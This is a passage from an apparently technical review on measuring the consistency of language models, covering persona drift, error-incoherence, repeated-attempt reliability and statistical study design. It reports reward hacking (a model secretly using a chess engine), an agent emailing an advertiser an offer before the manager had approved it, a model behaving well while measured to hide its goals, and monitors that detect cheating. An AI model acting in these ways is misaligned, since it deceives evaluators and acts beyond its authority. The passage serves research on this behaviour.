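ICC = 1 / (1 + 2) = 0.33

In introductions four times as long, the variance between personas would be 16 and the variance within them 8, so the ICC would be 0.67. A low ICC for a stylistic feature can therefore mean that the text was too short to measure it well.

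The two studies also used different models and personas, so their figures don't show how much more consistent one model's survey answers are than its writing. A high ICC doesn't always mean that a model played its character well. Qwen3-4B had the most consistent style partly because it relied on a template, and 13.6 percent of its introductions opened with the same sentence pattern.

The survey study also shows that answers generated in separate contexts can be coherent. GPT-5-mini answered each question without seeing its other answers, yet the personas' answers were more strongly correlated than real people's. Suchecki and Florès measured this with a statistic that would be 15 if the answers to the 15 questions were unrelated and 1 if they were all perfectly correlated. It was 9.67 for people and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. The shared persona description can produce this pattern because the model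 draws on the same few values for many questions.

This makes the simulated respondents steady but too predictable. The persona's attributes predicted 73 percent of the variance in GPT-5-mini's answers but only 19 percent in people's. The model's answers correlated at 0.26 with those of the real person behind each persona, while a simple statistical model fitted to human answers reached 0.44 with the same attributes. Repeated sampling doesn't restore the missing individual differences, since the variation between runs was only 12 percent as large as the variation among people that their attributes didn't explain.

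### Drift in long coding sessions

*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a model's default helpful-assistant persona changes during long programming sessions, in which the model edits files and runs tools over hundreds or thousands of steps.

They forked real sessions at several points and asked unrelated questions, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" They also asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like a typical assistant. A model might say it had no preferences after filler but choose Python after real coding work. *Drift* here is the difference between the two scores.

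In the main comparison, 23 models answered questions at up to 12 places in one session of 1,242 user turns. Seventeen of them drifted by about 0.3 points or more. Among the models tested at all 12 places, the shift ranged from −0.15 for Command R7B to +0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Nemotron Super 120B. The negative shift means that Command R7B sounded slightly more like an assistant after the coding session. Questions about identity, such as "Are you a person?", produced much less drift than questions about preferences. The models still described themselves as AI systems but talked more freely about what they liked.

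Most of the shift described as "drift" was already there at the first measurement rather than building up gradually, and a wider test of 57 sessions found that it declined slightly afterwards. Most tests used a window of about 30,000 characters, which could have hidden a slow build-up, but untruncated contexts gave the same pattern. *Compaction*, in which coding software periodically shortens a session's history, had almost no effect on the scores, with an average change of −0.03 over 169 compactions.

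Text from unrelated sessions, or from the same session in a shuffled order, caused a similar shift. This suggests that the models were responding to the general style of a coding conversation rather than to a particular history with the user. All 23 models in the main comparison were given a session written by Claude, so most were continuing another model's text. How much they drift after their own work remains untested.

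The size of the effect depends heavily on the judge. In the wider test, the main judge found an average shift of 0.165 points for Claude Sonnet 5, but five judges disagreed even about its direction, and their combined estimate was only about 1 percent of the scale. The judges agreed more about which models drifted more. Simple counts of features such as hedging phrases and expressions of preference also changed in the main session, so the effect there wasn't an artifact of the judge's scoring.

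The researchers drew only one response to each question at each point, so the main comparison can't separate drift from ordinary sampling variation for any single answer. Averaging over questions and points reduces this problem. In the wider test they drew three samples, but the drift scores average over these samples and so don't show how often a model would claim a favourite language in one fork and deny having one in another.

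A short reminder that the model is an AI without preferences returned most scores to near the maximum. It also raised the scores of models that had hardly drifted, and the researchers conclude that it works as a general reset. This is unsurprising, because the reminder nearly gives away the expected answer.

The shift can cause practical problems. When told to write one command and nothing else, the four Anthropic models in the main comparison broke the format more often after the coding session than after filler. Newer models often followed such instructions almost perfectly, but some still drift. In an extension from September 2026, Ding and colleagues measured a shift of 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5 and almost none for GPT-6, with Claude Fable 5.1 in between.

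## Errors that vary from one attempt to the next

Some mistakes recur in every sample, like the self-consistent factual errors that Tan and colleagues counted, while others appear in one sample and not the next. To learn how very advanced AI systems would fail, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Hot Mess of AI* which kind prevails as models grow more capable and take on longer tasks. They call a system a hot mess if it fails differently each time. A system that fails the same way every time may instead be pursuing a goal its developers did not intend.

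The phrase comes from Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who proposed that more intelligent agents behave less coherently and later co-wrote the 2026 paper. The evidence in 2023 was a small survey. Five people ranked 60 AI models, organisms, famous humans and institutions by intelligence, and six others ranked the same list by coherence. Entities ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. The 2026 paper adds measurements of actual models.

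### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Suppose a model answers one question many times. Its *bias* is the distance between its average answer and the correct one, and its *variance* is how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. The total error is bias² + variance, and *error-incoherence* is the share that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

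The researchers add up the variance across a set of questions and divide it by the total error. The score is 0 when the model's errors are the same in every sample, and 1 when its average answer is right and all the error comes from variation between samples.

The tasks included two multiple-choice tests, GPQA on advanced science and MMLU on general knowledge. In SWE-bench, an agent fixes bugs in real software, and automated tests check the fixes. Safety questions covered topics such as self-preservation and changes to a model's training objectives. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025.

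Each question had at least 30 samples. For GPQA and MMLU, these came from ten prompts, sampled three times each, that differed in the example questions placed before the real one. The variance on those tests therefore includes some sensitivity to the prompt as well as the random choice of tokens.

### A question with two options

The simplest version of the measure uses squared distances. Write the correct answer as (1, 0) and the wrong one as (0, 1), and let p be the probability that the model answers correctly. A wrong answer then has a squared error of 1² + 1² = 2, and the average answer is (p, 1 − p). This gives

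error = 2(1 − p)

bias² = 2(1 − p)²

variance = 2p(1 − p)

error-incoherence = 2p(1 − p) / 2(1 − p) = p

The variance in this case is also the probability that two samples disagree.

| Probability of a correct answer | Error | Two samples disagree | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

A model that is right 90 percent of the time and one that is right 10 percent of the time are equally variable, but their error-incoherence scores are 0.9 and 0.1. If a model's accuracy improves from 50 to 90 percent, its samples disagree much less often, yet its error-incoherence rises. A higher score for a more accurate model is therefore not evidence that the model has become more erratic.

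The measure is more informative across several questions. Suppose two models average 90 percent accuracy on ten questions. One has a 90 percent chance of answering each question correctly, which gives it an error-incoherence of 0.9. The other is always right on nine questions and always wrong on the tenth, so its error-incoherence is 0. For models with equal accuracy, error-incoherence shows whether they fail on the same questions each time. If their accuracy differs, the score also reflects that difference.

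Hägele and colleagues used squared error for SWE-bench, so an agent's error-incoherence on any single software test equals its pass rate on that test. For multiple-choice questions, the commercial models gave a probability for each option instead of choosing one, and the researchers mainly used a formula based on *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. With this format, a model that gives the correct option a probability of 60 percent in every sample has some error but no variance.

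In the comparison of model sizes, each sample was a single letter. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, show that the main formula depends even more sharply on accuracy for these samples. The score is close to 1 whenever the most common answer is correct. They ran the original code on invented sets of nine answers. A model that was right eight times scored 1.000, and one that gave the same wrong answer eight times scored 0.125. A model that split its answers evenly among three options, which is as unstable as possible, scored 0.940.

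### Longer reasoning and larger models

The clearest finding is that error-incoherence rose with length when Hägele and colleagues grouped questions by how long the models reasoned about them or, in SWE-bench, by how many actions they took. The dependence on accuracy doesn't easily explain this, because models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about longest, and a uniform drop in accuracy would lower the two-option score.

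Harder questions also tend to come with longer reasoning, so the researchers split the samples for each question at the median length. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was clearly higher in the longer one. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that a short argument may plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long one can support more. The higher error-incoherence could then come from the questions rather than the models.

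An unusually long response may be a sign that the model has trouble settling on an answer. The experiment can't rule this out, because the researchers observed the length of each response but didn't set it. When they raised the models' reasoning budgets, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, so more reasoning doesn't always make errors more variable.

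The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. Error-incoherence was lower in larger Qwen3 models on easy questions, but stayed level or rose with size on the hardest ones, though the researchers call the rise noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar rise on the hardest questions, but Llama 3 models did not.

Graham and colleagues applied four other measures to the same answers, including how often two samples disagreed and how often a sample differed from the model's usual answer. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four measures fell from the smallest to the largest model in all three families. Larger models contradicted themselves less often, even where a greater share of their remaining errors came from variance. This is compatible with the earlier analysis by Hägele and colleagues, who had said that total error and error-incoherence could move in opposite directions, though only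 Graham and colleagues measured how stable the answers are.

Size had a clearer effect in another experiment in the original paper. The researchers trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. However, the networks ran at temperature zero from 4,096 different starting points, so the variance was between inputs, not repeated samples.

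Hägele and colleagues reduced error-incoherence by *ensembling*, which means averaging several answers. They drew 320 samples from o4-mini for each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Averaging E samples divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged. If bias² and variance start out equal, averaging four samples lowers error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.25 / 1.25, or 0.2. Hägele and colleagues point out that ensembling is often impractical for an agent, which usually can't undo one attempt before starting the next.

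### Agents on repeated attempts

Research on agents uses two scores for repeated attempts. *Pass@k* is the chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts, and *pass^k* is the chance of succeeding every time. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, estimates pass^k for that task as

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With six successes in eight attempts, for example, pass^2 is 15/28, or 0.54. This predicts future reliability only if the attempts are independent and the conditions stay the same.

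The two scores can rank agents differently. In one *Bank-World* setting, a Gemini model completed 19 of 25 tasks at least once in eight attempts, but none of them every time. A Claude Opus model completed 17 at least once, including six that it completed every time.

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) ran agents three times on each of 100 tasks in simulated office jobs. The best agent, GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest reasoning setting, succeeded in 68.2 percent of runs. Of the 94 tasks with three graded runs, it completed 84.0 percent at least once and 50.0 percent all three times. Those figures would be about 97 and 32 percent if it had the same 68.2 percent chance of success on every task. Much of the variation in its results therefore comes from differences between tasks.

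In one task, the agent worked as a television programming director whose schedule change displaced an advertiser's show. It did everything correctly in one of three runs. In the other two, it offered the advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had approved it, and in one of those it later tried to withdraw the offer. Succeeding in another run would not undo this error, because the advertiser would already have received the email.

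The simulated colleagues were also language models, running at temperature 1, so some of the variation between runs came from them. The benchmark includes only tasks that at least one of four models had failed at least once. Inconsistent results are therefore probably more common in it than in ordinary office work.

*FinancialAuditBench* (2026) reports pass^k for eleven models over eight attempts. If p is an agent's success rate on a task, pass^1 is the average of p and pass^2 is the average of p². These two numbers are enough to calculate the squared-error version of error-incoherence:

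chance that two attempts differ = 2 × (pass^1 − pass^2)

error-incoherence = (pass^1 − pass^2) / (1 − pass^1)

The last two columns of the table apply these formulas to six of the models.

| Model | One attempt | Both of two | All eight | Two attempts differ | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
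| GPT-6 Astra | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are equally accurate on a single attempt, but over eight attempts GLM-5.2 passes some tasks every time, while Kimi K3 passes almost no task every time. Kimi K3's results also change between attempts more often than Claude Opus 5.5's, but its error-incoherence is lower because it makes many more errors overall.

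All six scores are below 0.3, so most of the error on these audit tasks is consistent failure. But pass/fail scoring treats all failures as the same, so an agent that failed every attempt by making a different mistake each time would look perfectly consistent. The scores therefore don't necessarily conflict with the idea that errors on long tasks are mostly variable.

Rankings change on other benchmarks too. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth for success on a single attempt but second for its estimated chance of succeeding all 20 times, at 46.89 percent. Kimi K3 succeeded at least once on 93.89 percent of tasks, but its estimated chance of succeeding every time was 17.60 percent. By contrast, on one category of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had the same score for passing at least one of three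 attempts as for passing all three, so it must have solved each of those tasks either every time or never.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models five attempts at each task in GAIA and in the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, at temperature zero where the models allowed it. They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the fraction of attempts that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

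Consistency was low in every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their runs vary more. A small model can also get a high consistency score by failing every time. That may be why the results differ from those of Graham and colleagues, since a small model that doesn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question can pick a different wrong letter in each sample, which makes it inconsistent.

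### Whether variable errors count against a consistent goal

"Incoherent" is a misleading word for errors that vary across samples. Hägele and colleagues' multiple-choice scores compare final answers and ignore the reasoning, so each response may argue for its answer without contradicting itself. In a safety question about being disconnected, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two options in almost every sample. (The researchers chose this example because it was among the most variable.)

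Soon after the paper appeared, the LessWrong user RobertM objected in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that it switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the ordinary meaning. One of the paper's authors replied that the term had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The author also said that they had not studied whether errors within a single transcript are correlated, and agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications for AI safety. The paper now uses the term "error-incoherence".

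The disagreement about goals remains. Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM replied that a model could have tiny errors, almost all of them from variance, and still pursue goals that conflict with people's interests. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such a model would be much less worrying, because any unintended goal would vary across copies of the model and over time.

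The experiments give some support to the first part of that answer but very little to the second. They show that the outcomes of separate samples differ more when the responses are longer, but not that a model changes its aim partway through a response. A model could adopt an aim by chance at the start of each sample and pursue it to the end, like the imaginary model that flips a coin and then repeats the result. A commenter on RobertM's post argued that such a model would be unstable, since it might pick a new goal whenever it lost track of what it had done the day before. The objection is reasonable for a model with no lasting memory, but a model with saved notes could keep the same goal.

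Consistent errors are also weak evidence of a goal. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question every time probably lacks some knowledge. Similarly, RobertM argues that the smaller networks that imitated an algorithm missed the target because they could not follow the path, not because they had a different goal.

Sohl-Dickstein argues that the errors of a model that hides its goals would show up as bias, because the model would consistently bring about an outcome its developers don't want. RobertM expects such a model to behave well while researchers are measuring it. The only errors in the data would then be ordinary slips, and the model would get a high error-incoherence score. RobertM seems right, since the method can only classify errors that occur during the test.

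Pursuing one goal consistently can even require varied behaviour. Another commenter pointed out that the best strategy in many games is to choose moves at random, as it was for the security patrol that Gu and colleagues simulated. This doesn't affect tests with one correct answer, but it makes their results harder to apply to agents in the world.

Hägele and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that only a tiny fraction of the systems that could produce a sequence of actions steadily pursue one fixed goal, so developers shouldn't expect to get such a system without considerable effort. RobertM countered, with an answer written by Claude, that systems that produce grammatical English are just as rare, yet training produces them. Sohl-Dickstein accepted the comparison but said it was still unclear what would happen when a powerful model falls short of its training goal. Hägele and colleagues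 also warn that if developers train for the wrong goal, consistent errors could come to dominate as models improve.

Graham and colleagues identify two reasons other than incoherence that a model's answers can vary. The question may be ambiguous, or the model may have no preference between the options. They wrote 175 questions meant to exclude both, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They sampled 20 responses to each question and had another model sort them into incompatible positions. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. The questions tend to have answers that developers train their models to give, which probably made these models' answers more consistent.

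Models that researchers had trained to misbehave were much less stable. A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned to write insecure code averaged about 2.4 positions and gave five incompatible accounts of who it was. When asked about goals its developers hadn't intended, it said in one sample that it sought maximum power and in another that it wanted to make the world a better place. The narrow training may be responsible for this apparent incoherence. Two other fine-tuned models, which gave politically slanted answers on economics, returned to normal consistency when the researchers mixed ordinary examples into their training data.

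## How to measure and report both kinds of consistency

Hägele et al. and Graham et al. reached different conclusions from the same answers because they chose to measure different properties. Anyone who wants to know whether an assistant is, say, consistently cautious has to make several such choices before drawing any samples.

### What counts as a trait

Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, define traits purely by behaviour. They take a set of inputs together with the model's responses and apply a function that gives the whole set one score, such as the percentage of answers that are true. A trait is a particular value of that score, s. A model exhibits the trait consistently if the scores of repeated sets stay close to s, which they measure by

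mean squared deviation = average of (score − s)² = variance of the scores + (average score − s)²

Suppose the trait is "always cautious", so that s = 1. A model that averages 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.05 has a deviation of 0.05² + 0.1² = 0.0125. A model that scores exactly 0.8 every time has a deviation of 0.2² = 0.04. The second model is less consistent by this definition, even though its scores never vary, because they are further from the target. To measure steadiness alone, a researcher should set s to the model's average, which leaves only the variance.

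The definition also leaves the choice of inputs open, and a trait can disappear when they change slightly. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told GPT-6 Astra that it was being evaluated on its ability to play chess. The model secretly used a chess engine in all 20 attempts, which on their own would suggest a perfectly stable habit. When Hoang added a file defining "your own ability" as what the model could work out for itself, it used the engine in none of five attempts. Five attempts are too few to show that the cheating had stopped, since a model that still cheated 45 percent of the time would play five clean games about 5 percent of the time. But they do show that the file mattered. If it had made no difference, the chance that the five clean games would be exactly the five with the file is one in 53,130.

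Measuring consistency across samples requires several responses to the same question. In their tests of beliefs and intentions, Ward and colleagues set the temperature to zero, collected one response per question, and drew many random batches of questions, reusing the stored responses. The scores therefore differed between batches only because the questions did. A model that would repeat every answer word for word would show the same spread as one that would change half of them, so these experiments don't measure across-sample stability.

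For yes-or-no scores, the spread in such a test follows from the average. If a model passes a proportion μ of the questions and each batch has n questions, the standard deviation of the batch scores is about √(μ(1 − μ)/n). With 100 questions, that is 0.05 for a model that passes half of them and 0.03 for one that passes 90 percent. Ward and colleagues acknowledge this. Models with very high or very low scores will therefore always look more consistent than models in the middle, and any model will look more consistent with larger batches.

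### A design for one trait

Suppose a researcher wants to know how cautious an assistant's advice is. The following design can measure coherence and stability together:

1. Name the property and the unit. Here the property is how strongly the advice favours avoiding risk, and the unit is a single response to a first message.
2. Fix the model version, system prompt, temperature, reasoning setting and tools, and write down the dates. The temperature should be the one that users get. Web search should be off, or the researcher should save the pages that each run retrieved.
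3. Write 20 questions, such as whether to put one's savings into a brother's restaurant, and three wordings of each. People should check that the wordings mean the same.
4. Draw ten responses to each of the 60 prompts, each in a new conversation. Shuffle the order of the calls, so that a change in the service doesn't affect one question more than the others.
5. Score four passages in each response, at positions chosen in advance, from 0 (urges the risky option) to 10 (advises against any risk).

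This produces 600 responses and 2,400 scores. If the study also includes questions to the assistant about its own caution, they belong in separate conversations because of Kocielnik and colleagues' sycophancy result.

*Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological testing applied to models, repeats psychology's distinction between lasting traits and temporary states. The design can partly separate the two. Caution that appears in all ten responses may be a trait, while caution that runs through one response but is missing from the next is more like a state.

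### Dividing up the variation

The scores form a *nested* structure, in which passages belong to responses, responses to wordings and wordings to questions. A nested analysis treats each score as a sum:

score = overall average + question effect + wording effect + sample effect + passage effect

It then estimates the variance of each effect. The table shows invented results for the cautious assistant.

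| Source of variation | Number of units | Mean square | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 20 | 126.7 | 1.0 |
| Wordings of a question | 60 | 6.7 | 0.1 |
| Samples for a wording | 600 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| Passages in a response | 2,400 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The mean squares are calculated as in the formula for the intraclass correlation, except that each distance is between an average and the average one level up. For samples, this is the distance between a response's average and the average for its wording, and the divisor is 600 − 60, or 540.

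Each mean square also includes the variation from the levels below. Response averages would differ a little even if every response came from a model with exactly the same leaning, because each average rests on only four passages. Subtracting removes this contribution:

variance between samples = (2.7 − 0.3) / 4 = 0.6

variance between wordings = (6.7 − 2.7) / 40 = 0.1

variance between questions = (126.7 − 6.7) / 120 = 1.0

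The divisors are the numbers of scores for each response, wording and question.

Variances are easier to interpret when converted into typical differences between two scores. Two passages from one response typically differ by √(2 × 0.3), or 0.77 points. Two passages from separate responses to the same prompt differ by √(2 × 0.9), or 1.34 points. If the prompt is also reworded, the difference rises to 1.41 points. This assistant's responses are therefore fairly coherent, but its advice changes noticeably when someone asks again, and rewording the question adds little further change.

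Passages from one response are not independent evidence, because the model wrote the later ones with the earlier ones in its context. In this example, 40 passages from ten responses to one prompt give an estimate of the model's average for that prompt no more precise than 13 passages from 13 separate responses would. Scoring more passages from the same ten responses hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 15 independent passages. For the imaginary model that flips a coin and then repeats the result, 40 passages from ten responses provide exactly as much information as ten coin flips.

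The mistake becomes more serious when a researcher calculates the error of the overall average. Treating all 2,400 scores as independent gives a standard error of √(2.0/2,400), or 0.03 points. The correct calculation divides each variance by its own number of units:

√(1.0/20 + 0.1/60 + 0.6/600 + 0.3/2,400) = 0.23

The true uncertainty is eight times as large, nearly all of it because there are only 20 questions. If the researcher wants to know only about those 20 questions, the question term drops out and the uncertainty shrinks to 0.05. The same data can therefore support a precise estimate for this particular test but only a rough one for cautiousness in general.

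Two patterns can mislead the analysis. If an assistant always opened boldly and closed with warnings, its passage variance would be large and look like random incoherence, even though every response followed the same course. Comparing the average score at each of the four positions would reveal this. The estimated variance between samples can also be negative when passages within a response balance each other, as the numbers in a list often do, because response averages then differ less than the variation among passages would suggest. Software that replaces the negative estimate with zero hides this balancing.

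### Telling a wording effect from chance

Comparing average answers tends to exaggerate the difference between wordings, even when each wording is sampled repeatedly. For the imaginary model that answers yes half the time regardless of wording, the yes rates for two wordings will typically differ by 0.22 with ten samples of each.

Oesterheld removed this bias in an experiment on whether consistency could serve as a sign of philosophical competence. Models rated critiques of arguments, including 398 versions with slightly changed wording, and he drew 20 to 40 ratings for each version. If X and Y are the ratings for two versions and n is the number of samples of each, he estimated the squared difference between the model's true averages as

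(average of X − average of Y)² − (variance of X + variance of Y) / n

For the model that answers yes half the time, both terms average 0.05, so their difference averages zero. Individual estimates can be negative, so they are useful only when averaged over many pairs.

Oesterheld then divided by the variance of the model's ratings across the whole dataset. Otherwise, a model that rated everything a 6 would look perfectly robust to rewording. The correction is imperfect because a model can raise its overall variance by giving many extreme ratings. Across 32 models, those that judged critiques worse were somewhat less consistent, with a correlation of 0.38, or 0.19 with one outlier included. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, was among the most consistent.

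A model can be almost perfectly repeatable and still respond strongly to changes in the prompt's wording. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) gave three models six facts about each of 340 participants in a US survey and had them predict each person's answers to two questions on vaccines. They ran one prompt ten times and measured repeatability with *Krippendorff's alpha*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.97. Yet when the researchers moved the person's political party from the end of the description to the beginning, Claude's agreement with the real answers on one question rose by 0.12 from a starting value well below 0.5.

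GPT-5.4-mini's alpha was only 0.60 on whether vaccines are safe. This may be partly because it predicted agreement or strong agreement for everyone. Alpha, like the intraclass correlation, tends to be low when a model's predictions differ little from person to person.

Huang and Lee varied the position of the party and the style of the prompt for every person, so they could estimate the average effect of each change. The design for the cautious assistant could do the same by wording each of the 20 questions as a casual message, a formal message and a list of facts. If each question has its own three paraphrases instead, the analysis can estimate how much wording matters, but not which kind. Having only three wordings per question is also the weakest part of the design. The estimated wording variance is 0.10, with a standard error of about 0.04 if the effects follow a normal distribution.

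### How many samples to draw

The standard error of a proportion p from n independent samples is √(p(1 − p)/n). When p is near 0.5, the standard error is 0.16 with 10 samples and 0.035 with 200. A model that recommends caution half the time will usually do so two to eight times in ten samples. Ten samples can therefore identify a nearly fixed answer but can't reliably distinguish a 40 percent tendency from a 60 percent one. With 200 samples from each of two models, a difference of 10 percentage points is barely detectable.

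Detecting rare behaviour requires many more samples. If a behaviour occurs with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n samples is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows how many samples are needed for that chance to reach 95 percent.

| How often the behaviour occurs | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 |
| 5 percent | 59 |
| 1 percent | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 |

By the same formula, if a behaviour never appears in n samples, its true rate is probably below about 3/n. Ten responses without the behaviour are compatible with a rate as high as about 26 percent (3/n is only a rough approximation for so few samples), and 300 with a rate as high as 1 percent. These figures apply only to the prompt tested, or to the situations of interest if the prompts were drawn from them at random. Three hundred samples of one harmless question don't rule out a behaviour that another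 question would trigger every time.

When the total number of responses is fixed, the best split between questions and samples depends on the aim. The cautious-assistant study could divide its 600 responses among 100 questions, with three wordings per question and two samples per wording. This would reduce the standard error of the overall average from 0.23 to 0.11. Two samples per prompt are enough to estimate the typical variation between samples, because the analysis pools 300 pairs. But they provide almost no information about any one question. A researcher who wants to know whether advice about chest pain is stable should draw a few hundred responses to that question.

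### Deciding whether two answers agree

The results of any of these designs depend on how agreement is scored. *Exact match* works for multiple-choice answers and whole numbers but counts any difference in phrasing as a disagreement. *Text similarity* allows for some differences in phrasing, but it can score a contradiction higher than a paraphrase. "You should take the medicine with food" and "You should not take the medicine with food" share seven of their eight different words, while "Have it at mealtimes" shares none with the first sentence and means nearly the same. Measures based on embeddings handle synonyms better, though adding "not" may still change the score very little.

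*Entailment* models, which assess whether one text implies or contradicts another, address this problem directly. They also distinguish contradictions from omissions, which matters when long answers cover different points. A *model judge*, a language model with written scoring instructions, can apply almost any standard, including a caution scale from 0 to 10, but its own errors and biases affect the results.

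In *Estimating LLM Consistency*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,976 people to find out how well automatic measures match people's judgement. The researchers took 50 questions about short stories and 50 real requests to chatbots, divided them among three small open models and drew ten responses to each. Participants rated the similarity of pairs of responses on a six-point scale. At least five people rated each pair, and the researchers averaged the ratings after dropping the highest and lowest.

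Four measures of text similarity correlated with the human ratings at between 0.71 and 0.75. Two count shared words and phrases and two use embeddings, so using embeddings improved the correlation very little. The type of prompt made a larger difference. On the story questions, the correlations ranged from 0.53 to 0.91 depending on the model and measure, but on the real requests they ranged from 0.51 to 0.70. Researchers who validate a measure on short factual answers may therefore trust it too much on ordinary conversations.

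Wu and colleagues then scored each response by its average similarity to the other nine. The best measure, the Universal Sentence Encoder, an embedding method, reached a correlation of about 0.80 with the human version of that score, ahead of semantic entropy. They argue that this is still too low for automatic scores to replace people. The correlation may also overstate how good the measures are. Story questions tend to have one short answer, while real requests tend to have many possible answers, so a measure can reach a high correlation by separating the two kinds of prompt, even if it isn't good at detecting conflicts between two answers to the same prompt.

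The researchers could predict from a single response how much others would resemble it, without drawing more samples at prediction time. They combined 16 statistics on the model's uncertainty at each token, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.82 with human ratings. This makes sense, since token probabilities describe what else the model might have written. However, the researchers fitted the combination to those ratings using 90 percent of the responses and tested it on the rest. Unless they kept all ten responses to each prompt on the same side of that split, the test responses had near-duplicates in the training data, and the 0.82 is too high. The method also needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide, and the study's responses were short, averaging 53 tokens.

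Human ratings are also an imperfect standard. Agreement between raters had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72, even after the researchers removed the extremes.

Judging behaviour over a whole run is harder, because an agent may take hundreds of actions. For its Frontier AI Trends Report, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used a model to check each agent's full reasoning and actions for cheating. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cheating that people had identified. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

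Rates from a judge are lower bounds only if false alarms are very rare. Suppose 1 percent of runs involve cheating, and a judge catches 80 percent of those but also flags 2 percent of the honest ones. It will report 0.8 + 1.98, or about 2.8 percent, nearly three times the true rate, and most of the runs it flags will be honest. If a check against human labels gives the judge's detection rate d and false-alarm rate f, the correction is

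true rate = (reported rate − f) / (d − f)

For the caution study, the judge should score each passage in a separate call, without the rest of the response. A judge that reads all four passages together has its earlier scores in context when it gives later ones, so it may make a response look more coherent than it is. Scoring some passages twice shows how much of the passage variance comes from the judge. The drawback of separate calls is that a passage may be hard to understand on its own, which is another reason for people to check a sample of the scores.

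### The average or the spread

Two assistants could both average 5 on the caution scale, one by scoring 5 every time and the other by scoring 2 on half its responses and 8 on the rest. Whether they are equally cautious depends on what the score is used for.

One argument for reporting the average is that it describes the model's overall tendency and treats variation from token sampling as noise. Oesterheld uses consistency in this sense, requiring only that equivalent questions get similar answers on average over many samples. Anyone who can draw and combine many samples will also get something close to the average, so they can avoid most of the variation between single samples. Huang and Lee combined samples by taking each model's most common answer over ten runs as its prediction for a person. They then repeated the analysis 500 times with a single randomly chosen run, and the direction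 of every effect on the predicted distribution stayed the same. This check takes little effort and shows whether a conclusion depends on combining runs.

The spread matters because a person who asks for advice usually gets one response, and the second assistant never gives a response that matches its average. Even the standard deviation can hide this, since a model whose scores are spread evenly over a range can have the same standard deviation as one that takes two opposite positions. The shares of cautious, neutral and bold responses are more informative.

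Ward and colleagues found a change in consistency that the average did not show. They began conversations with ten question-and-answer pairs, varying how truthful the answers were, and then had models answer more questions. When the earlier answers were mostly false, GPT-4's average truthfulness changed little, but its scores varied much more from one conversation to the next.

For yes-or-no scores, a modest fall in the average can widen the spread by itself. Over ten independent answers, the standard deviation of the average score is 0.095 for a model that is right 90 percent of the time and 0.126 for one that is right 80 percent of the time. A much larger increase would mean that answers in the same conversation tend to be right or wrong together. If r is the correlation between any two of them, the variance for ten answers is multiplied by 1 + 9r, so a correlation of only 0.3 nearly doubles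 the standard deviation. Researchers can therefore test for dependence within conversations by comparing the observed spread with the spread expected from independent answers, using only the scores they already have.

Neither statistic measures whether a model's answers are correct. In Huang and Lee's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers were almost perfectly repeatable, but it predicted that 34 percent of the participants would disagree that vaccines are safe, when 4 percent did.

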